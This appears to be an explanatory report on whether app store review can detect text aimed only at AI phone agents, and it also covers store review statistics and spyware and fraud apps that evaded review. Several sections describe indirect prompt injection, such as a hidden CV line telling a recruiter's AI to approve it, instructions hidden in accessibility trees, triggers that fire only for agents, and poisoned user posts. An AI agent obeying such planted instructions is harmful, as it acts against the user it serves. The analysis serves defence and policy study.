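# Can app store and platform review catch content aimed only at AI agents?

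## How AI agents read apps, and what a store reviews

People use app stores to find and install software, mostly on phones. The best known are Google Play, for Android phones, and Apple's App Store, for iPhones. Both stores check apps and updates before publishing them and again afterwards, a process called app review. A store can inspect an app's files without running them (static analysis), run the app in an isolated environment and observe what it does (dynamic analysis), or have a person try it. The store looks for harms to the person using the phone, such as stolen passwords or hidden charges.

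An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as tapping, typing or running commands, to carry out a user's request. Google's assistant Gemini has done this on some Android phones since March 2026, starting with six apps. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found 114 apps on the list for the stable version of Android by 12 November, and 20 more in a test version. An app can present text to an agent that the user never sees, and the agent may act on it. App review developed around what apps do to people, so it is far from clear that it can catch text written for agents.

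### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to summarise their notes. The agent works in a loop: it observes the screen, decides on one action, performs it and observes again. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, writes the loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

where $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $m_t$ is what it has kept from earlier steps, and $a_t$ is the next action. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent's policy, in practice a language model and the software around it. For the notes request, the first observation is a home screen and the action is to open the notes app. Next comes a list of titles, and the agent taps one. It reads the note, keeps the text, goes back and opens another, until it has enough to write the summary.

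Only $g$ comes from the user. The phone and its apps supply $o_t$, and much of $m_t$ consists of old observations. A sentence the agent read in a note may therefore still be in the model's input when it chooses an action three screens later.

*Android Computer Control*, part of Google's Android Developers documentation, describes how a preinstalled assistant runs this loop. The assistant requests a session covering up to six apps, and the system asks the user for permission. The apps then run in the background on a virtual display, where the assistant captures the screen and simulates taps, swipes and typing. It can hand control back to the user, for instance to confirm a transaction. The notes app's developer doesn't have to do anything for this to work.

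Other agents come from outside companies and research groups. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*. The agent runs on a computer connected to the phone through Android's debugging interface. It takes a screenshot, sends it to a model with the task and the action history, turns the reply into a tap or typed text, and repeats. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete, an error stops it, or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

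### Screenshots and accessibility trees

A model that handles images can read the words in a screenshot. The accessibility tree is a structured description of the same screen. The phone provides it to screen readers, the programs that read a screen aloud for blind users. Each element appears in the tree as a node with its text, position and allowed actions. A search button drawn as a magnifying glass has no words on it, so the developer attaches a description for the screen reader to read aloud.

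Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues explain in *Not an A11y* (2026) that many agents read the accessibility tree because doing so takes fewer resources and is more reliable than using screenshots alone. The two agent frameworks they studied rely mainly on the tree and supplement it with screenshots. The agent in *Coati* (2026) combines both with a record of which app is in front and where the input focus is, and is designed to handle a partial or empty tree. Google's documentation for Computer Control, by contrast, describes an assistant that navigates using screenshots.

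Neither input matches what a person sees. The app itself reports the tree, and its nodes need not correspond one-to-one to the elements of the interface, according to Android Developers' reference page *AccessibilityNodeInfo*. An agent could filter out nodes that are marked as not visible to the user, but that property applies to the node as a whole. The magnifying glass, for example, is visible, but its description, which is meant for blind users, appears nowhere on the screen. Text that is in the tree but not on the screen is therefore normal, and a check that treated all of it as suspect would flag well-made apps. Zhang and colleagues point out that screenshots copy the phone's complete image buffer, including details that a person looking at the screen cannot make out.

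### Functions, tools and skills

An agent can also use an app without going through its screen. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* describes a system that lets an app offer named functions to agents, such as a notes app's function for listing all notes. The developer describes each function in a sentence of ordinary language. A software library collects these descriptions into a file in the app, and Android indexes the file. The agent then searches the index, picks the function that suits the request and calls it, so a single call replaces tapping through the app. Android Developers announced in February 2026 that Gemini could already use such functions for calendars, notes and tasks on phones from several manufacturers, but as of May the integration was still a private preview with trusted testers.

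Beyond phones, the equivalent is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Under its specification, each tool has a name, an optional description and a definition of the inputs it expects. The software that runs the agent can place these in the model's context, which is the text the model works from.

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt at startup. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before any request. The agent reads a skill's main instruction file when a task seems to call for it, and opens further files only as needed. All of this text is meant to instruct the agent, so commands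 addressed to an agent are not in themselves suspicious, and a reviewer has to judge whether they serve the user.

### Why a model can take data for a command

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows it as if the user had given it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the CV. For the notes request, the line could be in a note someone else shared with the user.

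David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers learned to pass the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database cannot run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

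The software around a model labels which passages come from the user, which are the model's own reasoning and which came from a tool, and developers train the model to give them different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much those labels affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which label a passage had. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. For text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifier's average probability that it was reasoning was 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text, so style outweighed the label. This test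 used a single small model, but the researchers found the same pattern in other models when they labelled text that sounded like a user as tool output.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) adds a proof that injections cannot be perfectly prevented in any model that handles instructions and data in one shared representation with no enforced separation between them. The proof does not establish how rare successful injections can become, which is more useful to know when deciding what to screen.

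An injected instruction does nothing until an agent reads it. It needs no permission from the phone and contains no code, so it differs from the harmful programs that a review process looks for.

### Three kinds of agent-only content

Agent-only content reaches an agent, but the human user does not see it or would not normally read it. Some of it is text that people cannot see or are unlikely to notice. An app can put words in the accessibility tree that it never draws, or put them in the screen image in a form that people do not notice. Deivasigamani and colleagues list nine places where a phone agent can meet an injected instruction, and only one of them exists solely in the tree. In most of the others, including notifications, web pages, calendar entries and notes, the user could in principle read the text, but it is doubtful that they would when the agent is working on a virtual display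 in the background. Google offers a live view of the task, but a user who watches every screen saves little effort by delegating. In practice, a good deal of visible text probably becomes agent-only because nobody is looking at it.

Another kind is text that an app displays only when an agent seems to be operating it. The condition that activates the text is called a trigger. *Invisible to Humans, Triggered by Agents* (2025) describes one that responds to automated input. A person who tests such an app by hand won't see the text, however careful they are. Websites can also treat agents differently. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) measured this practice and found that sites that did this usually refused agents access and rarely changed the content. This is mildly reassuring about the web, but it isn't evidence about apps.

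The remaining kind is text in packages that agents read and people rarely do: skills, tool descriptions, and the function descriptions inside an Android app. Nobody has to hide this text. Anyone can open the files, but there can be a lot to read and people aren't in the habit of reading it. Anthropic calls the amount of material that a skill can hold "effectively unbounded" and advises users to read through the files of any skill from a less trusted source before using it. Probably few users do, but a store could, because the text is included in the submission.

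### What a store receives, and what arrives later

A developer who submits an app typically sends the store the package (the program and its bundled files), the listing that shoppers see, and a test account if the app requires a login. Much of the app's content arrives only afterwards. The notes app may fetch content from the developer's server, show advertisements that an outside network selects at the moment of display, and synchronise notes that other people wrote. *MIRAGE* (2026) studies an attacker who controls only ordinary user posts, such as product reviews, and does not alter the app, the agent or the operating system. Even a flawless review of the package would miss this attack, because the developer may have done nothing wrong and the package contained nothing malicious when the store reviewed it.

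The three kinds of agent-only content only partly follow this split. Function descriptions are in the package. The accessibility tree exists only while the app runs, and its text can come from the package or from a server. A trigger's condition may be in the code a store receives while its text is kept elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol lets a service change its list of tools over time, so an agent may later read a different description from the one somebody approved.

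Another risk comes from using apps together. On their blog, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) discuss the programmer Simon Willison's observation that data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A notes app with shared notes supplies the first two, and an email app supplies the third. Each app could pass review on its own, but a store that reviews apps one at a time would not see the dangerous combination, which arises on the user's phone in a single session.

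### Who could act

The store decides what to publish and what to remove, on the basis of the submission and whatever its later checks turn up.

The maker of the operating system decides which apps agents can operate. Android Developers' rules for Computer Control allow only agents on an approved list to use the framework. Those agents may operate an app only if it is on a second list, it is not on a list of blocked apps, and the user has consented. Siddiqui found that each entry on the list of allowed apps pairs the app's name with its signing certificate, so that only the official Play Store version qualifies. This check is separate from the store's own review and allows far fewer apps. It does not vet the posts and advertisements that later appear in those apps, and it does not cover agents that work through the debugging interface.

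The agent maker chooses which inputs the model reads, how the software labels them, and when the agent must stop and ask. It can also restrict its agent to fewer apps than the system allows.

The developer controls what the app displays and which functions it offers. According to Android Developers' *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, developers are in control with AppFunctions or their own server, while the preinstalled assistant is in control with Computer Control. In Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, Google already tells developers who build language models into their apps to mark user posts, third-party web data and shared files as untrusted. This advice relies on the developer being honest, but sometimes the developer is the attacker.

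One company can fill several of these four roles. On its own Pixel phones, Google runs the store and makes both the operating system and the agent, so it could in principle connect what it learns in each role. No single company sees the whole chain when a user runs a research group's agent on another manufacturer's phone, with an app from some other store.

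## How stores look for malicious apps, and what their figures show

Before a store reviews an app, it checks who the developer is. Apple's *Third Report on Risk Assessment and Risk Mitigation Measures* (2025) gives the fullest description of the whole process. Apple wrote it to comply with EU law and withheld some details from the published version as confidential. Google's yearly blog post, *Keeping Google Play & Android app ecosystems safe in 2025*, gives results and lists new measures but explains few of the checks, so some apparent differences between the stores may only reflect what the companies disclose.

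### Checking the developer

Developers must give Apple identity information and accept its terms before they can publish in the App Store. Those who enrol through Apple's developer app also verify their identity with a driving licence or other government photo ID. Apple checks names against sanctions lists, looks for links to accounts it has closed, and tries to block people who register several accounts. In 2025 it rejected over 138,000 enrolments and closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Google banned over 80,000 accounts that had tried to publish harmful apps.

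These checks don't examine the app itself. They work best against people the store has caught before, and an attacker with genuine documents and no record of violations will probably pass. Some evidence suggests that bad apps tend to come from the same developers. *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025) summarises an older study in which Fuqi and colleagues recorded the App Store daily for a year and a half. Over 73% of the developers who had an app removed eventually lost all of their apps. But closing a developer's account would produce the same pattern, because it removes all of their apps at once.

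Google is also extending identity checks to developers who distribute their apps outside its store. It planned to open developer verification to all Android developers during 2026. Students and hobbyists can skip the full requirements if they distribute to a limited number of devices.

### Inspecting the files

Apple's automated tools examine the program and the assets bundled with it. They look for web addresses that Apple has already linked to harmful content, suspicious keywords, similarities to known malicious apps, and code that could change what the app does after approval. This static analysis can examine parts of a program that never run during a test, but it covers only what the developer submitted. Developers can also scramble their code to make it hard to read, and even honest developers do this to protect their work.

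Comparing an app with earlier ones helps against repackaging. *Scaling Up* (2025) describes repackaging as taking a trusted app apart, adding malicious code and republishing it, sometimes in an official store. Apple uses AI to analyse how similar apps are and to flag suspicious changes in updates.

Apple's tools also interpret text and images stored in the app, so they would process a hidden instruction included in the package. But the threats Apple names are mostly addresses, code and the traits of known offenders. An instruction to an AI agent doesn't have to resemble any of these, and nothing in the published part of Apple's description suggests that its tools look for one.

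Google runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, but it does not list them, and the number alone doesn't show what they cover. Google has also added generative AI models to help its reviewers find complex malicious patterns. Some checks now run while the developer is still writing the app or preparing to submit it, and catch problems such as broken privacy policy links.

### Running the app

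For dynamic analysis, Apple automatically installs the app on a device, launches it and explores it. This can reveal behaviour that is hard to work out from scrambled code, as well as content that the developer's server sends during the test. It misses anything the app doesn't do during the test, such as a feature that only works in another country or after a certain date. Google's account of 2025 does not describe this stage.

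Automated exploration might expose agent-only content that a human tester would miss. Apple's test produces automated input, which might set off the trigger in *Invisible to Humans, Triggered by Agents*, whereas a person's finger would not. This would help only if the test also recorded the text that appeared and something then recognised it as an instruction.

### Human review

Every app and update that Apple approves also goes to a human reviewer, who sees the signals from the automated tools and tries the app's features. The reviewer can judge whether the app's behaviour suits its purpose. Apple's example is a calculator that asks for access to photos or the microphone. Software can easily detect the request, but deciding that a calculator doesn't need that access takes some judgement.

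Apple has over 500 reviewers. If 500 people working 40-hour weeks shared the 9.1 million submissions of 2025, each submission would get about seven minutes. The true average may be somewhat longer, because automated checks may stop some submissions first and many updates are presumably small, but it still can't be very long. Staffing has grown from 596 content moderators in the first half of 2025, according to Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), to 687 in the first half of 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Those totals include people who moderate advertisements and user reviews as well as apps.

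Google has a human review team too, but does not say that a person looks at every app. In either store, a reviewer who looks only at the screen will not see text that exists only in the accessibility tree.

### Checking again after publication

Apple concedes that its first review will not catch everything, and that some developers work hard to hide what their apps do. In one common method, which Apple calls bait-and-switch, the app looks like a simple game during review, and the developer later switches it to fraudulent content. Apple therefore uses automated tools to capture the content of published apps at different times. Other tools scan user reviews for complaints. When a tool flags an app, a person decides whether to remove it. Google also rechecks published apps, but gives no details of how or how often.

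User complaints are likely to be a weak signal for agent-only content. Users can describe a fake bank page in a review because they saw it, but if their agent reads a hidden instruction, they see only that the agent did something odd, and may well blame the agent.

Posts by an app's users are another gap in store review. Apple says it cannot monitor, and cannot reasonably be expected to police, content inside other companies' apps. It requires apps with user posts to provide a filter and ways to report offensive content and block abusive users. Apple therefore leaves developers to deal with the attack in *MIRAGE*, which works through such posts.

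### Scanning on the phone

Google Play Protect, Android's built-in scanner, checks apps from Google Play and other sources, and warns the user or blocks the app if it finds a threat. Google says it scans over 350 billion apps a day, which must count the same app again on every phone. In 2025 its real-time scanning identified over 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play.

Another Play Protect feature, which now covers 2.8 billion devices, blocks an app if it requests permissions that fraudsters often abuse and the user is trying to install it from a browser or messaging app. Because the feature checks the app's source and permissions, it can block an app that nobody has yet identified as malicious. An instruction to an agent requests no permissions, so this feature cannot detect it.

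Apple's *About App Store security* describes no comparable scanner on the iPhone. Apple relies on app review to keep malicious apps off the phone, and on the operating system to limit the damage they can do. Apple says the phone's protections are not designed to guard against choices a user might be tricked into making. An agent that grants an app access on the user's behalf raises the same problem.

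### Removal

When Apple finds that a published app breaks its rules, it usually works with the developer to fix the problem. In cases of fraud or malicious activity, it removes the app immediately and can notify the people who downloaded it. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It removed 90,608 of these for fraud and 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps. Developers appealed 26,305 removals, and Apple restored 423 apps.

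Google's Play Protect can act on apps already installed on a phone as well as new ones. On both systems, somebody first has to recognise the app as harmful.

### What the 2025 figures count

The headline figures use several different units.

| 2025 figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Apple: 9,100,620 reviewed | Submissions of new apps and updates, including repeat attempts |
| Apple: 2,093,244 rejected | Submissions that broke any guideline |
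| Apple: over 22,000 rejected for hidden or undocumented features | Submissions |
| Apple: nearly 59,000 removed for changing after approval | Published apps |
| Google: over 1.75 million stopped | Apps that broke any Google Play policy |
| Google: over 80,000 banned | Developer accounts |
| Google Play Protect: over 27 million found | New malicious apps from outside Google Play |

Apple rejected 23% of submissions, mostly for ordinary faults. It recorded 1,354,418 rejections under "Performance", which covers problems such as unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions. Another 151,159, about 7% of rejected submissions, came under "Safety", which includes offensive content and risks of physical harm. The categories add up to more than the total because one submission can break several guidelines. Apple has no separate category for malware, which could fall under more than one heading, or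 for instructions aimed at AI agents.

The rejections for hidden features are more relevant, but they make up only about 1% of the total, and a hidden feature can be harmless. The only figure in the table that specifically counts malicious apps is the 27 million found by Play Protect. Those apps came from outside Google Play, so the figure doesn't show how well Google reviews its own store.

The figure of nearly 59,000 apps that changed after approval is in some ways the most informative, because it is a partial count of what the first review let through. Apple says the changes were intended to commit financial fraud, but does not say how long the apps were available or how many people downloaded them.

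### The argument over "malicious" apps

In announcing its 2025 figures, Apple said that it acted to "block bad actors from distributing malicious software", and gave the 2 million rejections in the same sentence. After researchers found spyware that had been in the App Store for six months, the blogger Nick Heer (2026) questioned that sentence in *Government Malware Was Just Sitting in Apple’s App Store for Months*. He thought it would be extraordinary if over a fifth of submissions were fraudulent, and guessed that 2 million was the total for all rejections, whatever the reason.

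He was right. Apple's transparency report gives 2,093,244 as the total for all rejections, and later in the announcement Apple describes the 2 million as submissions that failed to meet its guidelines.

Tsai (2026), in *UltraMob Government Malware in the App Store*, also complains that Apple counts the same bad app again each time a developer resubmits it. According to a footnote in the transparency report, developers may indeed submit an app several times before Apple approves it. Apple does not say how many different apps the 2 million rejections represent. It did call the submissions "problematic", not malicious, and it publishes the breakdown by guideline, but someone who read only Apple's sentence about the submissions would almost certainly be misled.

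Google's figure of 1.75 million apps has also been misreported, though Google did less to cause the error. The company described them as "policy-violating apps", but a headline in the technology publication heise called them malicious.

### Why nobody can work out a detection rate

A detection rate for review before publication would be

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{C}{C + M}$$

where $C$ is the number of harmful apps the store caught before publication and $M$ is the number it missed. Suppose Store A and Store B each catch 20,000 harmful apps in a year, while 1,000 get past Store A and 20,000 get past Store B. Store A has a detection rate of 95% and Store B has one of 50%, yet both could announce the same number of blocked apps.

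Neither Apple nor Google publishes $C$, which is counted together with rejections for other reasons. Apple's count of bait-and-switch apps gives part of $M$, but no store can count the harmful apps it never finds. Neither company publishes a false-positive rate either. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them, but not all of those rejections were mistakes, because the developer may have fixed a real fault before resubmitting.

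Changes from year to year don't settle the matter either, because the totals can fall for different reasons. Google stopped 2.36 million apps and blocked 158,000 developer accounts in 2024, according to the technology site TechSpot, so both figures fell sharply in 2025. Heise reports that Google credits its preventive measures, which may well be right. But the new checks before submission would also lower the count of stopped apps by letting honest developers correct errors earlier, and the count would also fall if Google became worse at spotting bad apps.

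Apple's rejections, by contrast, rose from 1.93 million in 2024 (MacRumors, *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data*, 2025) to 2.09 million. Submissions grew faster, so the share Apple rejected fell from about 25% to 23%.

Apple's bait-and-switch figures are more erratic. MacRumors' *App Store Stopped 1.6 Million 'Risky' and 'Untrustworthy' Apps From Defrauding Users* (2022) reports that 155,000 apps were rejected or removed in 2021 for changing their function or concept after approval. Apple reports 17,000 apps "blocked or removed" for 2024 and nearly 59,000 "removed" for 2025. It would be unwise to infer a trend from these three figures, because the differences may reflect changes in fraudsters' habits, in Apple's tools, or in the definition, as the wording also changed.

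The share of apps that are harmful is also different from the chance that a user encounters one. Tsai suspects that the store holds many undiscovered malicious apps, partly because people who look for scams in their spare time keep finding them. Heer (2026), in *Is the App Store 'Infested' With Malicious Apps?*, thinks Tsai is probably right, but doubts that someone who downloads an app at random is likely to get malware. Both can be true, since most apps have few downloads. In the study by Fuqi and colleagues, only about 5% of the removed apps had ever ranked among the top 1,500. Tsai's evidence shows that review misses some malicious apps, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are, because people who hunt for scams look where they expect to find them.

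### What outsiders have measured

An independent estimate needs a representative sample of published apps and a reliable way to tell which are harmful. Recent studies of Google Play have trouble with one or both.

*Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (2025) looked for a narrower kind of violation, incorrect age ratings. The researchers used a model that handles images and text to predict each app's proper rating, then compared the prediction with the rating shown in the store. Of 2,172 apps with Google Play's "Teacher Approved" label, which is based on expert advice about what suits children, the model flagged 10.4% for possible violations. That share is surprisingly high for apps that get extra scrutiny, but some of the flags will be the model's errors, and an incorrect age rating does not make an app malware.

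The researchers also checked which apps were still in the store nine months later. Of the apps their model had flagged, 34.5% were gone, compared with 29.1% of the apps whose declared rating matched the model's. The gap would probably be much wider if removal were a good sign of a violation. Developers withdraw apps for their own reasons, and an outsider can't tell who removed an app.

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes training a model to predict app removal using information such as age rating, downloads and last update, then searching for apps whose "removed" or "not removed" label looked wrong. Removed apps had gone an average of 614 days without an update, compared with 371 for the others, which suggests that many were simply abandoned. Surprisingly, 76% of removed apps linked to a privacy policy, compared with 55% of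 the others. A possible explanation given in the study is that spammers fill in such fields to satisfy reviewers, which would make a complete listing poor evidence of an honest developer, but the data cannot confirm this.

*Scaling Up* cites reports that about 25% of Google Play's content is repackaged apps. Even if accurate, this figure is not a malware rate, because a repackaged app may contain nothing more harmful than someone else's advertisements.

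None of these studies counts malicious apps in a random sample of either store, and such a sample is hard for outsiders to collect. The crawler in *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (2025) collected listings for over a million apps in 2023 but only 395,396 program files. It skipped paid apps, and some other apps did not support the device it simulated. Taking the programs apart was slow, so the researchers analysed a random sample for each year instead of the whole collection. Apple and Google have every file, the download counts and the reasons for each removal, but their figures for 2025 include no audit of a random sample of published apps.

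## How harmful apps have passed review

Nobody outside the companies can say how many harmful apps pass review, but individual cases show how it happens. The app behaves harmlessly for the reviewer and later shows something else to the people the developer is targeting. This takes three forms, which often overlap. The app can change after approval, for example when the developer turns on a hidden part from a server. It can stay dormant until a trigger occurs, such as a certain date or a typed code. Or it can behave differently for different audiences, opening as a game for one person and a casino for another.

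In 2012, the security researchers Jon Oberheide and Charlie Miller showed that an app could recognise Bouncer, Google's automated scanner at the time. In 2013, Apple reviewed and approved an app that a team at Georgia Tech could later make malicious remotely.

### MySupport: dormant until someone enters a code

MySupport, which appeared on the App Store on 2 April 2026 as a tool for checking mobile coverage in Italy, was also spyware. Osservatorio Nessuno, an Italian digital rights group, calls the spyware UltraMob. Its report *UltraMob* (2026) traces part of the spyware's infrastructure to Robco, a little-known Italian surveillance company.

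The app's spying functions stayed off after download until the user ran a shortcut (a small automated routine on the iPhone) and entered a "Pro" code. Torpey (2026), in *Spyware From an Italian Surveillance Firm Sat on Apple’s App Store*, reports that the operators probably gave the code to chosen targets by phone or text message. Once the functions were on, the operators could record through the microphone, track the phone's location, and copy contacts, photos and videos.

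The app needed the user's permission for all this, and it had a pretext each time. An "audio test" had users repeat numbers aloud, and other tools offered to remove duplicate contacts and pictures. Unlike the calculator in Apple's example, a call-quality tool has an obvious use for a microphone. A network tool has less obvious reason to sort photos, and a suspicious reviewer might have asked about it. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, a technologist at Amnesty International who helped report the app, sees no very clear line between the data spyware operators want and the data some legitimate but invasive apps collect, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *For months, malware stayed on Apple’s App Store*.

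Reviewers had many chances to question the app. The developer released 11 versions in six months, and Apple says it reviews every update. It rejected nearly 800,000 updates in 2025. Yet it approved the app's last version, released on 30 September, which added code for reading WhatsApp chats through a flaw in iOS. The flaw had been public since August, and Apple had fixed it that month, so the code worked only on phones whose owners hadn't updated.

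Osservatorio Nessuno did not find MySupport by browsing the App Store. The group was studying fake support pages for Italian mobile operators, which distributed an Android version of the spyware, and a file on the same infrastructure pointed to the iPhone app. The researchers reported it to Apple on 1 October with Ó Cearbhaill's help. Apple removed it on 7 October, 188 days after its release. (Freedom of the Press Foundation dates the removal to the end of September, which can't be right if the researchers first contacted Apple in October.)

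Apple said it had found hidden code that harvested user data without disclosure. It found the code less than a week after learning which app to examine, which suggests that the hard part was picking this app out from all the others. Few people could have raised the alarm earlier, because the app had fewer than 5,000 downloads, according to an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower. Nobody has identified a victim.

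### Fake Meta Ads Manager apps: changed after approval

Businesses use the Meta Ads Manager app to run advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. On 30 November 2026, the security researcher Hussein Saleh searched the App Store for "ads manager", and the first result was a fake. In *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, Saleh (2026) counted 19 such apps, all released within 12 days.

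Apple had approved the apps as ordinary small tools, including a quotes app and a shop ledger. Each had a harmless part that reviewers saw and a hidden part that the developer could switch on remotely after approval. The switch required no update, so Apple received nothing new to review. The app was then labeled Meta Ads Manager, opened Facebook's real login page and stole the logged-in session. Two-factor authentication didn't help, because the user had already completed it before the theft.

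Saleh had tried one of these apps in 2025 with a test account. Within two to four hours, its advertising account and business portfolio had disappeared, and posts promoting dangerous organisations had appeared in his name. His evidence on the 2026 apps is a little less direct. He downloaded three and found that they contained the names of the cookies that keep a user logged in to Facebook. His evidence against the others is partly that they appear to come from the same template.

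Two of the apps also bought the top ad slot for that search, on consecutive days, so they appeared above Meta's own app. Tsai (2026), in *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store*, counts this as a second failure, separate from the failure of app review. Tsai also compares the remote switch to one that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, used in that game in 2020 to turn on its own payment system against Apple's rules. Honest developers use remote switches too, for example to release a new feature gradually, so a store can't reject every app that has one.

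Saleh reported the scheme to Apple in July 2025 and supplied samples and recordings. Apple removed the apps he had identified, one at a time. But its Product Security team eventually closed the report, according to a 9to5Mac article that Tsai quotes, explaining that malicious apps were outside its scope and that a separate team dealt with repeat offenders.

That division of work has some merit, since people who fix flaws in iOS are not necessarily the right people to judge fraudulent apps. But Saleh was reporting a weakness in the review process as well as a list of bad apps, and removing the apps did not fix the weakness. The scheme was back sixteen months later. Saleh published his findings on 1 December 2026, and he says all 19 apps were gone the next day. At least one had been in the store for about two weeks.

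### Deepfake apps: one version for reviewers, another for customers

In November 2026 the magazine WIRED reported on more than 400 connected apps and web domains that hid tools for making sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises the investigation, which drew on research by the nonprofit AI Forensics. The apps offered pet portraits, language lessons and fitness features (Patel, 2026, *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*). One app, Viefur, charged about $4 for digital coins to spend on turning pet photos into portraits.

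After each download, the app sent a server details about the new user, including their language and where they had come from. The server's reply determined which version the app showed. Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher at AI Forensics, told WIRED that clicking an associated advertisement on Facebook or Instagram before downloading appeared to be one trigger for the explicit version. Reviewers don't normally arrive through an advertisement, so they would have seen the pet portraits.

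Complaints were also unlikely to expose these apps. The apps harmed the people in the uploaded photos, who may never learn that the apps exist, and customers who came for the hidden tool had no reason to complain.

Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) describes the network as designed to evade App Store review. It isn't clear how long the apps had been available, but Meta says it banned the operator in 2025, so the operator was active well before Apple acted.

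The same network also got apps into Google Play, so the weakness isn't peculiar to Apple. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited. The figure of 400 combines both stores with websites, so we can't tell from it how many apps Google approved or whether Google did better than Apple. Gangwar also mentions a fake Chrome browser spotted on Google Play in October, and an earlier count of about 38 "nudify" apps on the two stores, with 483 million downloads in total. Many of those downloads were probably by people who used the apps for something else.

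Heer notes that disguised apps usually exist to get round bans on lucrative businesses such as gambling, illegal streaming and pornography, and links to a Brazilian case involving about sixty gambling apps. Most disguised apps are not spyware, but steady commercial demand pays for the development of methods that somebody with worse intentions can then copy.

### How much repeated testing helps

A store could respond by testing each app many times. Suppose that each run meets the trigger with probability $p$. One run then misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one run reveals the hidden behaviour is

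$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is about 63%. Other values look like this:

| Chance of meeting the trigger in one run | Chance of finding it in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

Testing for triggers that are merely rare looks manageable for Apple, which makes its own phones. If a run took one minute, 299 runs for each of the 9.1 million submissions Apple reviewed in 2025 would keep about 5,200 devices busy all year. However, the formula holds only if a person or program recognises the hidden behaviour when it appears.

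A zero chance of triggering the harmful behavior during review is a much bigger problem, and the attackers in these cases were aiming for it. A test that never enters MySupport's code will never reveal the spyware, so the 11 rounds of review were no better than one. A reviewer could ask the developer what a code unlocks, but would then depend on the developer's answer.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. A thousand runs on similar phones in the same place reveal little more than one run, because if the app's server treats one of them as a reviewer, it will probably treat them all that way. If half of all disguised apps have a trigger with $p = 0.01$ and the other half have a trigger that never occurs in review, a hundred runs would find about 32% of the apps, and a million would find no more than half.

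It may therefore be more useful to raise $p$ than $n$, by making the tests resemble what real users do. In the deepfake case, the store could have installed the apps through their own advertisements. In the Meta case, timing mattered most. $p$ was zero until the switch was turned on, but after that anyone who opened the app apparently saw the fake, so a single test after publication might have been enough. Apple does recheck published apps, and it removed nearly 59,000 in 2025 for changing after approval. Either Apple had not yet rechecked the 19 fakes, or the developers still hid that part from Apple when it did.

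An app that reacts to AI agents could exploit the same gap between testers and users. If nobody operates the app with an agent during review, and the store's automated input doesn't set off the trigger, $p$ is zero. For a user who delegates tasks to an agent, $p$ could be close to one.

Static analysis can find hidden code without triggering it. MySupport's hidden code was in the package that Apple received. The packages of the three fake Meta apps that Saleh examined contained the names of Facebook's login cookies, which a quotes app has no obvious use for. A check for mismatches between an app's code and its stated purpose might well have caught MySupport and the fake Meta apps, though it would also have raised some false alarms. The deepfake apps would have been harder to catch this way because they loaded their hidden interface from the web, so their packages probably contained less evidence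 of it.

### What holds attackers back

The phone still limits what an app can do after it passes review, although people disagree about how much those limits achieved against MySupport. Heer argues that the design of iOS hindered the spyware more than the App Store did, because users could refuse each request for access, whereas Apple's approval gave them a reason to trust the app. Tsai objects that iOS failed too, since the app's last version could read data outside its sandbox, the boundary meant to keep each app away from other apps' data. Heer seems to be right for most of the app's life, since the breach came in the final week and affected only phones with outdated software.

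The Android version shows what the same operators could do with fewer obstacles. Without needing an unknown flaw, it abused the accessibility services, which exist to help disabled people use a phone, to grant itself further permissions, turn off Play Protect and read live chats in several messaging apps. Torpey points out that this version never appeared on Google Play and takes that as some evidence that store review is a real barrier, but the operators may never have submitted it.

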